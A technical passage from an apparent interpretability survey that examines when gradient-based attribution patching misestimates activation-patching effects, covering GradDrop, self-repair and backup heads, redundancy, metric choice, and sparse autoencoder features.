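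The reported ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0 for the most significant false negatives that GradDrop corrected. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The median among all neurons was 0, because a neuron at an earlier token position can affect the final prediction only through later attention layers.

The direct effects are 5.35 and 12.2 times the size of the total effects, which fits the explanation well. If the direct and total effects have the same sign, the indirect effects are −4.35 and −11.2 times the total. Overestimating the indirect effects by 23% and 9% would reduce the scores to zero.

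The neuron with a ratio of 0 doesn't fit this explanation, because it has no direct effect to cancel. Two of its indirect paths could cancel each other, and GradDrop would also help with that, but the direct effect ratio doesn't measure this kind of cancellation. The evidence for the mechanism is therefore limited to two neurons on one prompt pair. There is broader evidence that GradDrop helps, since Kramár and colleagues found that it either reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged across their experiments.

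GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompt pairs, because close cancellation depends on the exact sizes of the two parts, which vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose the true effect is always 0.10, and the linear score is 0.01 on one pair in ten but correct on the rest. The average score is then 0.091, only 9% too low, so GradDrop has little left to correct. For neurons on a set of prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching.

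They also leave GradDrop out of their method for scoring edges. Edge scores already separate many of the paths that cancel in a component's score, so GradDrop would add less. With GradDrop, combining the two ends of most edges would also take (L + 1)/2 times as much computation.

### Cancellation between prompts

A component can also have effects of opposite sign on different prompts, which cancel in the average even if no paths cancel on any one prompt. Kramár and colleagues measure this with the cancellation ratio,

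1 − |Σ I| / Σ |I|,

where I is the component's true effect on one prompt pair and both sums run over all the pairs. The ratio is 0 if every effect has the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely.

Suppose a component has true effects of 1.0 and −0.6 on two prompt pairs. Its average effect is 0.2, and its cancellation ratio is 1 − 0.4/1.6 = 0.75. If the linear scores are 0.8 and −0.8, they average zero and the component disappears from the list.

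Averaging absolute values, as Kramár and colleagues do, keeps the component on the list with a score of 0.8. This is four times its true average effect, but verification can correct the overestimate. Kramár and colleagues found that effects often cancelled across IOI prompts, but they didn't measure how many false negatives the absolute values prevent.

### Self-repair

The negative indirect effects in these examples could come from any later computation, but they often come from later components that partly restore what a patch removed. Wang and colleagues found the first known case on IOI, when they ablated the three "name mover" heads and backup heads took over much of the copying.

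In Gong and colleagues' version of the experiment, removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. When they also held the eight known backup heads at their original outputs, the difference fell by another 0.57. The backup heads had therefore compensated for about two thirds of the total drop.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured the logit of the model's original top prediction. They also compared the direct effect of each later layer before and after the ablation.

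Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the prediction. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top prediction, lowered it less. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. That can't be the whole explanation, because the developers of Chinchilla 7B didn't use dropout.

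Replacing a whole layer is a large intervention. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads instead, in several model families and on ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Measurements in Pythia-1B over a million tokens showed self-repair for many heads.

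The compensation was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens, later components restored more than the head had contributed, so ablating the head improved the prediction. If later components restore 70% of a direct effect, a relative error in the linear score's indirect part grows by a factor of only 0.7/0.3 = 2.3 in the total. The severe amplification in the first example requires about 90%, which individual tokens can reach even if the average is much lower.

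### Several mechanisms

Part of the repair comes from the shared scale in layer normalization. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this scale offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider this a rough figure because the repair varies so much.

They also found "erasure" neurons, which partly remove what an earlier component wrote. If a head adds x to a logit and an erasure neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.3x. On more than 40% of the tokens where one head in Llama-7B had its largest direct effects, a single neuron in the last MLP layer offset at least a tenth of the effect. The neurons that do this vary with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

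Attention heads can play a similar role. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it lowers the logit of a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. When an ablation removes the component that predicted the repetition, the head no longer has that prediction to suppress.

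On IOI, McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference rose. This head and a similar one in layer 11 accounted for 39% of the total rise. The backup heads responded through a different mechanism. They had no large negative effect before the ablation but began to increase the logit difference after it.

### Compensation that causes no error

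Activation patching recomputes every later layer, so the true effect it measures already includes self-repair. A head with a large direct effect can therefore have a small true effect. A linear score that is also small is numerically correct, although some researchers see the small true effect as a weakness of ablation.

The gradient includes compensation too, because backpropagation follows the paths through later layers. In the erasure example, the direct path has a slope of 1 and the path through the erasure neuron has a slope of −0.7. These slopes add up to 0.3, so the linear score matches the true effect exactly.

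GradDrop handles this case less well. Suppose later layers cancel a direct effect of 1.00 completely and linearly, so the true effect and the plain linear score are both zero. If the compensation passes through one layer of a 12-layer model, the GradDrop score is 1.00/11 = 0.09, which is a false positive as an estimate of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues see some benefit in this, since it can help researchers notice components with a large but compensated direct effect.

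Rushing and Nanda think that incomplete self-repair rarely stops ablation from finding the main parts of a circuit. A few components have far larger effects than the rest, so they stay near the top of the ranking even after losing a large fraction of their effect. Ablation is less reliable for components near the cutoff, especially if self-repair is much stronger for some than for others.

### Compensation that the gradient gets wrong

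The gradient measures how strongly later components respond to a very small change, so the linear score is wrong if they respond differently to the full patch. Suppose removing a component directly lowers the metric by 1.00, and later components restore 0.70. The initial rate in the table is the amount they would restore if they responded to the full patch at the same rate as to a very small change.

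| Response of later components | Initial rate | True effect | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the change | 0.70 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Starts only after a large change | 0 | −0.30 | −1.00 |
| Starts strongly, then levels off | 0.95 | −0.30 | −0.05 |

Self-repair doesn't always cause false negatives. If the model's compensation starts late, the linear score is too large, and verification will reveal the error. The score can be too small if the compensation levels off, and the component may then be missed.

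McGrath and colleagues describe two toy models that show the same contrast. In both, an early component outputs x and a later component adds f, so the final output is x + f. In the erasure model, f = −x, so the output is always zero, and the true effect and the gradient are zero too. In the self-repair model, f is zero when x has its normal value u, and f equals u when x has any other value. Setting x to zero therefore leaves the output at u.

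The switch in the self-repair model has no derivative at x = u. In a smoother version, the backup would stay off for small changes in x and turn on for larger ones. The gradient would then be 1 and the linear score would be −u, although the true effect would still be zero.

### How linear is real compensation?

Several experiments suggest that real compensation is closer to a proportional response than to a switch, at least on average. McGrath and colleagues found an approximately linear relationship between a layer's direct effect and the compensation after its ablation. At layer 23, the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. But each point is a full ablation on a different prompt, so the points could lie on a line even if the response on each prompt were curved.

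A more direct test changes the activation in steps. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) did this in four language models judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. They then moved these neurons' activations from their values on one statement towards those on a matching statement with the opposite answer.

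They call the position on this line the dose, λ. It is 1 for the original activation, 0 at the midpoint and −1 for the activation from the matching statement. For each later neuron or direction r, they measured its contribution E to the answer at each dose and fitted a straight line,

Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ.

A negative slope γ means that r's contribution grows as the original signal disappears, so r compensates for the loss. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model.

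Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation is part of how the intact model already works, rather than a reaction that an ablation switches on. They found that the response is nearly linear as λ moves from 1 to −1, which is the change that activation patching with a matched prompt makes. If this holds more generally, the gradient should capture most of the compensation.

Errors large enough to matter are still possible despite this fit. The contributions at the test doses typically differed from the line by 9% of the full range of the response, and a linear score depends on the slope at λ = 1, not the average slope. When effects nearly cancel, an error of about 10% can be enough to hide a component. The fits also use averages over hundreds of statements, so they don't rule out irregular responses on individual prompts, such as those Rushing and Nanda saw.

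The replacement value also matters. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on the original statement and 2 on the matching one. Setting it to zero corresponds to a dose of λ = −3, well outside the range where the line applies. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response levels off beyond λ = −1, so a linear score would predict too much compensation there. They also attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalization, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate of roughly 30%. One likely reason is that swapping in a matched activation changes the length of the residual stream less than removing a head's contribution does.

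On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the linear rule, and all seven had negative slopes. This is consistent with the description of backup heads as dormant, because a head can contribute almost nothing on the clean prompt and still respond to a small change in an earlier head. The gradient for the earlier head includes that response.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. These heads look up information from earlier in the prompt. With each removal, the copy-suppression heads suppress less, until almost no suppression remains after the tenth. That part of the compensation can't grow any further, while the net response of the backup heads continues to increase, so the two responses depart from a straight line in different ways.

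The same paper also tests whether the backup heads respond directly to the missing retrieval heads. The test removes the retrieval heads' direct contribution from the inputs of selected later heads and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The backup heads' average response is then close to zero or slightly negative, so most of the compensation must depend on other paths. A researcher who scores only the direct edges from retrieval heads to backup heads could miss it.

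### Opposing layers in ordinary text

Cancelling paths are also common in unablated models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that in five of seven model families, adjacent layers tended to add partly opposite vectors to the residual stream, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers scaled one layer's output from zero to twice its normal size, the cosine similarity between that output and the next layer's changed almost linearly.

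They also examined the next layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes its response to small changes in its input. In adjacent pairs with this opposition, many of the directions that the first layer wrote most strongly had eigenvalues near −1. At −1, the next layer subtracts all of a small change along that direction, so the path around the layer and the path through it cancel. Another group of directions had eigenvalues near 0.5, which means the next layer reinforces the change.

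This pattern makes near-cancellation in linear scores plausible in many models, but Patrawala and colleagues didn't measure those scores or their errors. They didn't find the pattern in GPT-2, the source of much of the evidence on IOI, and they didn't study Pythia, where Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop. A component also writes in many directions at once, and the metric may depend on only a few of them.

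### Redundancy

If two components can do the same job, both methods can correctly give a small number for each, even when the two together matter a great deal. In the earlier rule M = x + y − xy, the true effects and linear scores of x and y are all zero. But removing x changes the rule to M = y, and patching y then lowers the metric from 1 to 0.

Gong and colleagues prove that a backup component can be impossible to detect from the intact model. They construct a backup and an irrelevant component with the same activation, the same gradient and the same single-ablation effect. Any score that uses only these quantities must be the same for both. Only removing the primary component reveals the difference.

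Their experiments on GPT-2 small show how much this matters. They ranked every head except the three name movers by several scores and checked how well each ranking picked out the eight known backup heads. The table gives the area under the recovery curve for each ranking, where 0.5 is chance.

| Score | Area |
|---|---|
| Exact effect of ablating each head alone | 0.603 |
| Plain linear score | 0.650 |
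| GradDrop | 0.665 |
| Growth in the exact effect after removing the name movers | 0.941 |
| Growth in the corrected linear score after removing the name movers | 0.938 |

In the intact model, exact ablation was no better than the gradient at finding the backup heads, so numerical error can't explain why the scores missed them. When Gong and colleagues compared the model with and without the name movers, a gradient score worked almost as well as exact ablation.

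Some forms of redundancy cause numerical error. Suppose the metric is the larger of two activations, M = max(x, y), with x = 1 and y = 0.9. Setting x to zero lowers the metric by only 0.1, because y is then the maximum. But the gradient with respect to x is 1, so the linear score is −1, ten times the true effect. For y, the true effect and the linear score are both zero. Verification would correct the score for x but give no reason to look at y.

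The comparison with and without the name movers works only if a researcher already knows which components to remove. Gong and colleagues repeated it with other sets of three heads, chosen to cause similar damage and lie at similar depths. With these sets, the comparison recovered the backup heads with an average area of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

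## How do the size of the change and the starting point affect the error?

A linear score is most accurate when the patch changes the activation only slightly, because the gradient then has less distance over which to change. The size of the change depends on the component and the corrupted prompt. The score also depends on where researchers take the gradient and which metric they differentiate, and one common metric makes every score zero.

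### Small and large activation gaps

Suppose a patch covers a fraction s of the activation gap δ. The linear score is s∇M·δ, and the quadratic part of the error is ½s²δᵀHδ. Halving s halves the score but cuts the quadratic error to a quarter, so the quadratic error relative to the score also halves. The remainder shrinks faster, since its bound is cubic in s.

The table shows this for the rule M(a) = eᵃ, starting from a = 0, where the slope is 1.

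| Gap | True effect | Linear score | Error as a share of the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.221 | 0.2 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.718 | 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 6.389 | 2 | 69% |

Larger gaps don't always produce larger errors, because the curve can bend one way and then the other, and the resulting errors can partly cancel. This happened for the attention weight whose margin rose from −2 to 6, where the score was only 4% too small.

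The length of the gap is also a poor guide to the error when comparing models. Zhang and Wang measured a median gap for attention heads of 0.73 in GPT-2 small and 4.81 in Gemma-2-2B. The gap was more than six times as long in Gemma-2-2B, but the median error was 5.1% in GPT-2 small and 7.4% in Gemma-2-2B. Activations in the two models have different scales, so the slope can change by very different amounts over the same distance.

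Gradient estimates tend to have large errors for coarse components, such as whole layers, because the outputs of these components add up many smaller changes. Suppose a layer's output is the sum of ten equal contributions that all move in the same direction, each with a linear score of 1 and a quadratic error of 0.04. The scores add up to 10. The separate errors add up to only 0.4, but each of the 45 pairs also contributes a cross term of 0.08, which brings the total error to 4. The relative error therefore rises from 4% for a single contribution to 40% for the whole layer. If the contributions moved in unrelated directions, many of the cross terms would cancel and the relative error would rise much less.

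Exact patching also shows that the effect of changing several components together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched several neighbouring MLP layers at once in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and compared the largest joint effect with the largest sum of the same layers' separate effects. The joint peak was 1.40 times as high for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Adding up single-layer effects would therefore underestimate the five-layer peak by 43%, even if each of those effects were exact.

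### Errors by type of component

Zhang and Wang's median errors roughly follow this pattern. They used factual prompts with one random token and measured the log-probability of the correct next token. A dash marks a combination they don't report.

| Patched activation | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 4.1% | – | 5.1% | 5.4% | 7.4% |
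| Neuron, after its activation function | 4.3% | 6.2% | – | – | – |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 35.2% | 35.4% | 32.8% | – | – |
| Residual stream after a layer | 45.4% | – | 42.1% | – | – |
| Whole MLP layer output | – | – | – | 45.6% | – |

In Pythia-410M, the median error is about eleven times as large for the residual stream as for a head. But size can't be the only cause, because a neuron's value before the activation function is a single number and still has an error of about a third.

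Kramár and colleagues expected gradient methods to work better for small components, and they recommend ordinary activation patching for whole layers or groups of layers. This is usually practical because a model has few layers. Pythia-410M has 384 heads but only 24 layers, so patching each layer's output across all positions takes 24 runs. Patching each position separately takes more runs, and a 1,024-token prompt in the 36-layer Pythia-12B would need 36,864. For such cases, Kramár and colleagues suggest the block method for a single prompt pair and subsampling for a set of prompts.

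The medians can also hide large errors in the most important heads. On factual prompts in Pythia-410M, the median error for a head was 4.1%, but the top-5 relative error was 68.7%. The two measures have different denominators, which makes the contrast stronger. Top-5 error uses the range of true effects as its denominator. When some heads have almost no effect, this range is at least as large as any single effect, so the five heads' errors must average at least 68.7% of their own effects.

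A plausible reason is that important heads often have the largest changes in activation. Most of the 384 heads may barely respond to the random token, so their gaps are short and their scores are accurate. If so, the median mainly reflects the heads that a researcher is least likely to care about.

### Why it helps to score a neuron after its activation function

Measuring a neuron after its activation function leaves the patch and its true effect unchanged. It changes only which quantity the linear score treats as changing in a straight line. Let z be a neuron's input, z′ its corrupted value, f the activation function and G′ the gradient of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. The two possible scores are:

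- before the activation function: G′ × f′(z) × (z′ − z)
- after the activation function: G′ × (f(z′) − f(z))

The first estimates the change in the neuron's output from a slope, while the second uses the actual change.

The residual stream has no equally convenient place to measure, because it feeds every later attention and MLP layer. The patch therefore passes through many nonlinear functions in parallel, and no single later activation contains the whole change.

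### The case of head 11 in layer 4

Attribution patching can underestimate a large effect when the patch is long. For the head it misplaced on IOI in GPT-2 small, the average true effect was 0.765 but the linear score was 0.174, so the metric's average slope over the whole patch was 4.4 times its slope at the start.

Zhang and Wang estimate the quadratic term at 0.230 over the full patch, which is larger than the linear score of 0.174. Over the first tenth of the patch, the linear term contributes 0.0174 and the quadratic term only 0.0023, so ignoring curvature would matter little. If the curvature stayed constant, the slope would rise steadily from 0.174 to 0.634 over the full patch and average 0.404. The actual average was 0.765, so on average the metric must have curved more strongly later in the patch than at the start.

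Zhang and Wang say that attribution patching tends to underestimate heads whose clean activations are large, because swapping a name then changes those activations a lot. They also suggest a more specific cause for one such head, which they describe as detecting repeated tokens. They think this function interacts nonlinearly with the swapped name.

The specific explanation is less convincing, because some of their labels for heads conflict with earlier work. For instance, they call head 7 in layer 10 a name mover, which would raise the correct name's logit, but Wang and colleagues classified it as a negative name mover, which lowers that logit. Such conflicts weaken explanations based on a head's function but don't affect the measured scores.

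### Comparing corruptions

Zhang and Wang repeated their measurements for attention heads with three sources of replacement activations: the prompt with a random token, a different prompt from the dataset (resampling), and a vector of zeros. The table gives the median errors of the uncorrected linear scores.

| Model and test | Random token | Resampled prompt | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, first check | 7.4% | 16.1% | 18.3% |
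| Gemma-2-2B, factual | – | 17.0% | 19.2% |
| Pythia-1B | 42.6% | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | – | 4.9% | 13.2% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | – | 13.3% | 9.4% |

No type of corruption consistently gives the lowest error. Random tokens gave the lowest error in Gemma-2-2B but by far the highest in Pythia-1B. Zhang and Wang treat the Pythia-1B figure as an outlier because it comes from only 320 measurements and the activation gaps were unusually large. These large gaps are a likely reason for the large error.

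Zeroing was worse than resampling in GPT-2 small but better in Pythia-410M. Some simple geometry shows how either order can arise. Zeroing an activation gives a gap of length |a|. If the replacement activation has the same length as the original, and the cosine of the angle between them is c, the gap has length

|a|√(2 − 2c).

At c = 0.95, this gap is only 0.32|a|, so a closely matched prompt makes a much smaller change than zeroing does. The two gaps are equal in length at c = ½, and an unrelated prompt (c = 0) makes a larger change than zeroing, 1.41|a|. The gaps also point in different directions, and the metric may curve by different amounts along them, so you can't tell from their lengths alone which error will be larger.

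All ten errors for resampling and zeroing are below 20%. This agrees with Kramár and colleagues' finding that the scores still ranked components fairly well with unrelated passages, and somewhat supports their guess that the method would also work for zero and mean ablation.

Errors from swapping names or other entities are harder to compare because Zhang and Wang report them on different scales. For swapped names on IOI, they give top-5 errors rather than medians. For 49 factual prompts with one landmark replaced by another, such as the Eiffel Tower by the Colosseum, the average absolute error was 0.0034 in GPT-2 small and 0.0027 in Pythia-410M. Without the sizes of the true effects, we can't tell whether the relative errors were large.

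The choice of corruption also changes the true effects that the scores estimate. Zhang and Nanda compared token replacement with adding strong random noise to the token embeddings. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the largest exact effect of patching MLP layers was two to five times as large with noise as with token replacement. They argue that noise can push the model into states unlike those it reaches on normal text, and they recommend replacing tokens where possible.

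### Choosing a prompt pair

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small, specific changes to the prompt when exploring a model, so that each component's effect is easier to interpret. Such changes should usually make the linear estimate more accurate too, since many components will have only a small gap between their original and replacement activations.

A prompt pair with small errors may still be the wrong pair for the question. On IOI, Zhang and Nanda first replaced the second mention of the repeated name with the other name in the sentence. With logit difference as the metric, exact patching detected only one of the three name movers. When they changed the first mention of the repeated name and the other name, almost every method they tried detected all three. A perfectly accurate linear score would have shown the same differences between the two pairs.

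Using more pairs doesn't necessarily reduce the error either, because averaging over more prompts only reduces the variation between them. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports that a component's errors are consistent across prompts for the same task. If a head's score is too low by 0.5 on every pair, the average over a thousand pairs is also too low by 0.5.

### The linearization point

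The gradients at the clean and corrupted activations can be very different. In the earlier example of a saturated attention head, a patch moved a key's score margin from 6 to −2. The slope of the attention weight is 0.0025 at the clean activation and 0.105 at the corrupted one. The clean gradient therefore predicts almost no change, while the corrupted gradient predicts a drop of 0.84, close to the true drop of 0.878.

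A backward pass on the corrupted prompt usually doesn't give the slope at the end of a noising patch, because the corrupted run changes every component, while the patch changes only one. To get that slope, a researcher has to patch the component into the clean run and take the gradient there, which requires a separate run for each component.

A two-component example shows the difference. Let M = xy, where x and y are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The product behaves like a circuit that needs both signals.

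| Experiment on x | True effect | Gradient on the clean prompt | Gradient on the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising (x goes from 1 to 0, y stays at 1) | −1 | 1, so the score is −1 | 0, so the score is 0 |
| Denoising (x goes from 0 to 1, y stays at 0) | 0 | 1, so the score is 1 | 0, so the score is 0 |

The two gradients differ completely, but each is exact for its own experiment, so the difference doesn't prove that either score is wrong. Noising requires the clean gradient because the other components keep their clean values, while denoising requires the corrupted gradient because they keep their corrupted values. Using the wrong gradient for an experiment can cause a large error even when the metric is linear in the patched component.

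Papers don't always make the direction clear. Zhang and Wang introduce the method with a gradient at the corrupted activation, but their definitions and description of the experiments start from the clean activation, so their error figures appear to describe noising.

Kramár and colleagues compared noising and denoising on their set of IOI prompts in Pythia-12B. The ranking from AtP\*, their corrected method, agreed notably less well with the true ranking for denoising than for noising. They say they have no satisfactory explanation. Restoring the answer may require several signals at once, though they don't test this. Most single patches would then have very small true effects, and even small errors could reorder them.

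Denoising doesn't always give poor results. Nanda also took the gradient on corrupted IOI prompts and found good agreement for individual heads in GPT-2 small. The two experiments used different models and different corrupted prompts, so the direction alone may not explain the poor result in Pythia-12B.

### When every score is zero

Some researchers want a metric that covers the whole output rather than one or two chosen tokens. A common choice is the KL divergence from the clean output. If p is the clean probability distribution over next tokens and q is the distribution after a patch, it is

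KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The derivative of this metric with respect to the logit for token i is qᵢ − pᵢ. On the unpatched clean run, q = p, so every linear score is zero. Rounding may leave tiny nonzero values, but a ranking based on them would be meaningless.

Suppose only two tokens are possible and the correct one has probability 0.9. If a patch lowers its logit margin by 2, its probability falls to 0.55 and the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.29. The linear score for this patch is zero, the same as for a patch that changes nothing.

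The same failure affects any smooth metric that measures distance from the clean output, such as the squared change in the logits.

The problem disappears if the gradient comes from the corrupted run, because q is then the corrupted distribution and qᵢ − pᵢ is generally not zero. Zhang and Nanda use KL divergence in this direction to measure how much closer a clean activation brings the corrupted output to the clean one. A linear estimate of that effect can work, although it can still have the usual errors.

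For noising, researchers can instead take gradients at points between the two prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a version of this approach that uses KL divergence, and explains that researchers often judge a circuit by its KL divergence from the full model, so the scores and the test use the same metric.

The results of a KL-based analysis can depend heavily on the number of gradients. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses a KL loss to attribute a model's behaviour to places in the network, then compares how similar the attributions are between conditions. With one gradient, the difference in similarity was 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. With four to seven gradients, it was between 0.26 and 0.31, and the intervals excluded zero. This comparison doesn't isolate the zero-gradient problem, because strong curvature of any kind could have a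 similar effect.

Accuracy is also unsuitable. It changes only when the top-ranked token changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

### Logit difference, log-probability and probability

Among metrics with a useful gradient, logit difference should be the easiest to approximate because it avoids the curvature of the final softmax. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts.

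Zhang and Wang's test on 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, measured before the activation function, also covered logit difference and probability.

| Metric | Median error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct token | 33.3% | 27.9–38.7% |
| Logit difference | 38.9% | 33.1–44.7% |
| Log-probability | 40.9% | 35.0–46.8% |
| Probability | 40.9% | 35.0–46.8% |

The intervals all overlap, so this test doesn't show a clear advantage for logit difference. It is probably also weak evidence about larger components. Zhang and Wang found that the relative errors for probability and log-probability differed by at most 0.03%, which they attribute to both metrics being nearly linear over such small changes. If a patch changes the log-probability by a small amount ε, the two relative errors should differ by roughly ε/2, so a difference of 0.03% suggests that patching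 one of these neurons changed the log-probability by about 0.001 or less.

For a larger patch, the linear score can be accurate for log-probability but far off for probability. Suppose a patch lowers the log-probability by 2 and the linear score for log-probability is exactly right. The probability p falls by 0.865p, but its linear score is −2p, which would make the new probability negative.

Kramár and colleagues also tested several metrics, including logit difference, on IOI in Pythia-12B. They compared the ranks from AtP\* with the true ranks and concluded that the method was not sensitive to the choice of metric. Scores can change a lot in size without changing the ranking, so this result doesn't show that the sizes were equally accurate. They had expected logit difference to favour the linear estimate, but used log-probability for their main results. Logit difference also depends on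 which wrong answer the researcher chooses for comparison, and that choice may be arbitrary when several completions are plausible.

Probability can't fall below zero, which can hide components from exact patching but not from the gradient. Zhang and Nanda looked for heads that work against the correct name on IOI. In their corrupted runs, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower the average by more than 0.03. One known negative head, head 10 in layer 11, had an effect of −0.022, which fell short of their detection threshold, but they did detect it using logit difference.

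A linear score can predict that a probability will fall by more than its starting value. In a simplified case with two tokens, lowering the right token's logit by 3 reduces its probability from 0.03 to 0.0015, a true effect of −0.028. The linear score is −0.087, about three times as large. It might make a head stand out when the true effect would not, but only because it predicts an impossible fall in probability.

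## Are gradients reliable for sparse autoencoder features?

Gradients usually give a good estimate of how a sparse autoencoder feature affects a model's output. They are much less reliable for estimating how one feature affects another, because that gradient passes through an encoder in which features can switch on and off abruptly.

### How the encoder and decoder work

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector x and computes a pre-activation for each feature,

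z = W x + c,

where W is a learned matrix and c a learned vector. An activation rule then sets most of the features to zero. The decoder rebuilds x from the few that remain. If fᵢ is the activation of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, then

x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + e,

where b is a constant vector and e is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the features miss. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, report that this error accounted for 1–15% of the variance in their SAEs for Pythia-70M.

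Three activation rules are common:

- ReLU keeps every positive pre-activation and sets the others to zero. The output rises continuously from zero.
- JumpReLU keeps a pre-activation if it exceeds a threshold θ and otherwise outputs zero. At the threshold, the output jumps from 0 to θ.
- Top-k keeps the k largest positive pre-activations. The cutoff depends on the other features, and the output jumps there too.

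*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that a ReLU encoder uses the same threshold to determine whether a feature is on and as the zero point for measuring its strength. A threshold high enough to screen out noise therefore makes real features look too weak. The jump in JumpReLU is meant to prevent this by separating the two uses. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) found that JumpReLU reconstructed Gemma 2 9B activations at least as well as top-k did at the same level of sparsity.

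### Patching a feature's activation

Suppose a researcher replaces fᵢ with its value fᵢ′ from the corrupted prompt and leaves e and the other features alone. The vector x changes by (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)vᵢ, so the linear score is

(fᵢ′ − fᵢ)(∇ₓM · vᵢ),

where ∇ₓM is the gradient of the metric with respect to x. One backward pass gives ∇ₓM, and each feature then needs only a dot product with its own direction.

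The encoder has already run on both prompts to produce the feature activations fᵢ and fᵢ′, so the gradient with respect to fᵢ doesn't pass through it. The patch enters the model through the decoder, which is linear. The metric is therefore as smooth in fᵢ as it is in x, and all of the error comes from curvature in later layers. Scoring a neuron after its activation function also helps, because the gradient then doesn't pass through that function.

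A feature that is inactive on the clean prompt still has a gradient, so it can have a nonzero score. If its activation is 3 on the corrupted prompt and the metric rises by 0.2 per unit along vᵢ, its score is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Zero ablation leaves an inactive feature unchanged, so its true effect and its score are both zero. Zero is an arbitrary replacement value for neurons, but *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) defends it for features because a feature is nonzero only when it moves x away from the mean of x.

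A coding mistake can make every feature's gradient zero. If a program computes e as x minus the reconstruction and then adds e back to the reconstruction, the features' contributions cancel in the backward pass. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating e as a constant when they compute gradients. That change alone would force the gradients for earlier components to go through the encoder, so they also copy the gradient on x straight past the SAE. Earlier components then get the same scores as they would without the SAE.

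### Agreement with real ablations

Marks and colleagues compared linear scores with exact patching on 30 sentences in which the model has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject across a relative clause. The linear scores were generally accurate for both features and reconstruction errors, but they were too small in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the original and patched activations, were significantly more accurate there, so the researchers used them for their main results.

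Nanda had found poor scores in similar places in GPT-2 small when patching whole activations. For the first MLP layer, part of the reason may be that the SAE has only 5 active features on average, compared with 69 to 160 in the later MLP layers. A single feature therefore accounts for much more of the layer's output, and patching it makes a larger change. This doesn't explain the poor scores in the early residual stream, which has about as many active features as later layers.

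Zhang and Wang ran a test with more features, using JumpReLU SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. They patched features on 50 IOI prompts and kept those whose true effect exceeded 10⁻⁸ in magnitude.

| Layer | Features | Average absolute error | Correlation with true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,476 | 0.000048 | 0.9999 |
| 9 | 2,500 | 0.000669 | 0.9996 |

With a correlation of 0.9996, the typical error left after the best straight-line fit is about 3% of the spread in true effects. That correlation is far higher than the 0.52 implied by Syed and colleagues' comparison for edges.

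But the cutoff of 10⁻⁸ includes many features with almost no effect, and a correlation depends mostly on the few with large effects. If one feature had an effect of 1 and all the others had effects near 0.001, scoring the first accurately would bring the correlation close to 1, even if the others were in the wrong order. A correlation would also stay the same if every score were half the true effect. The average errors are hard to interpret without the average size of the effects.

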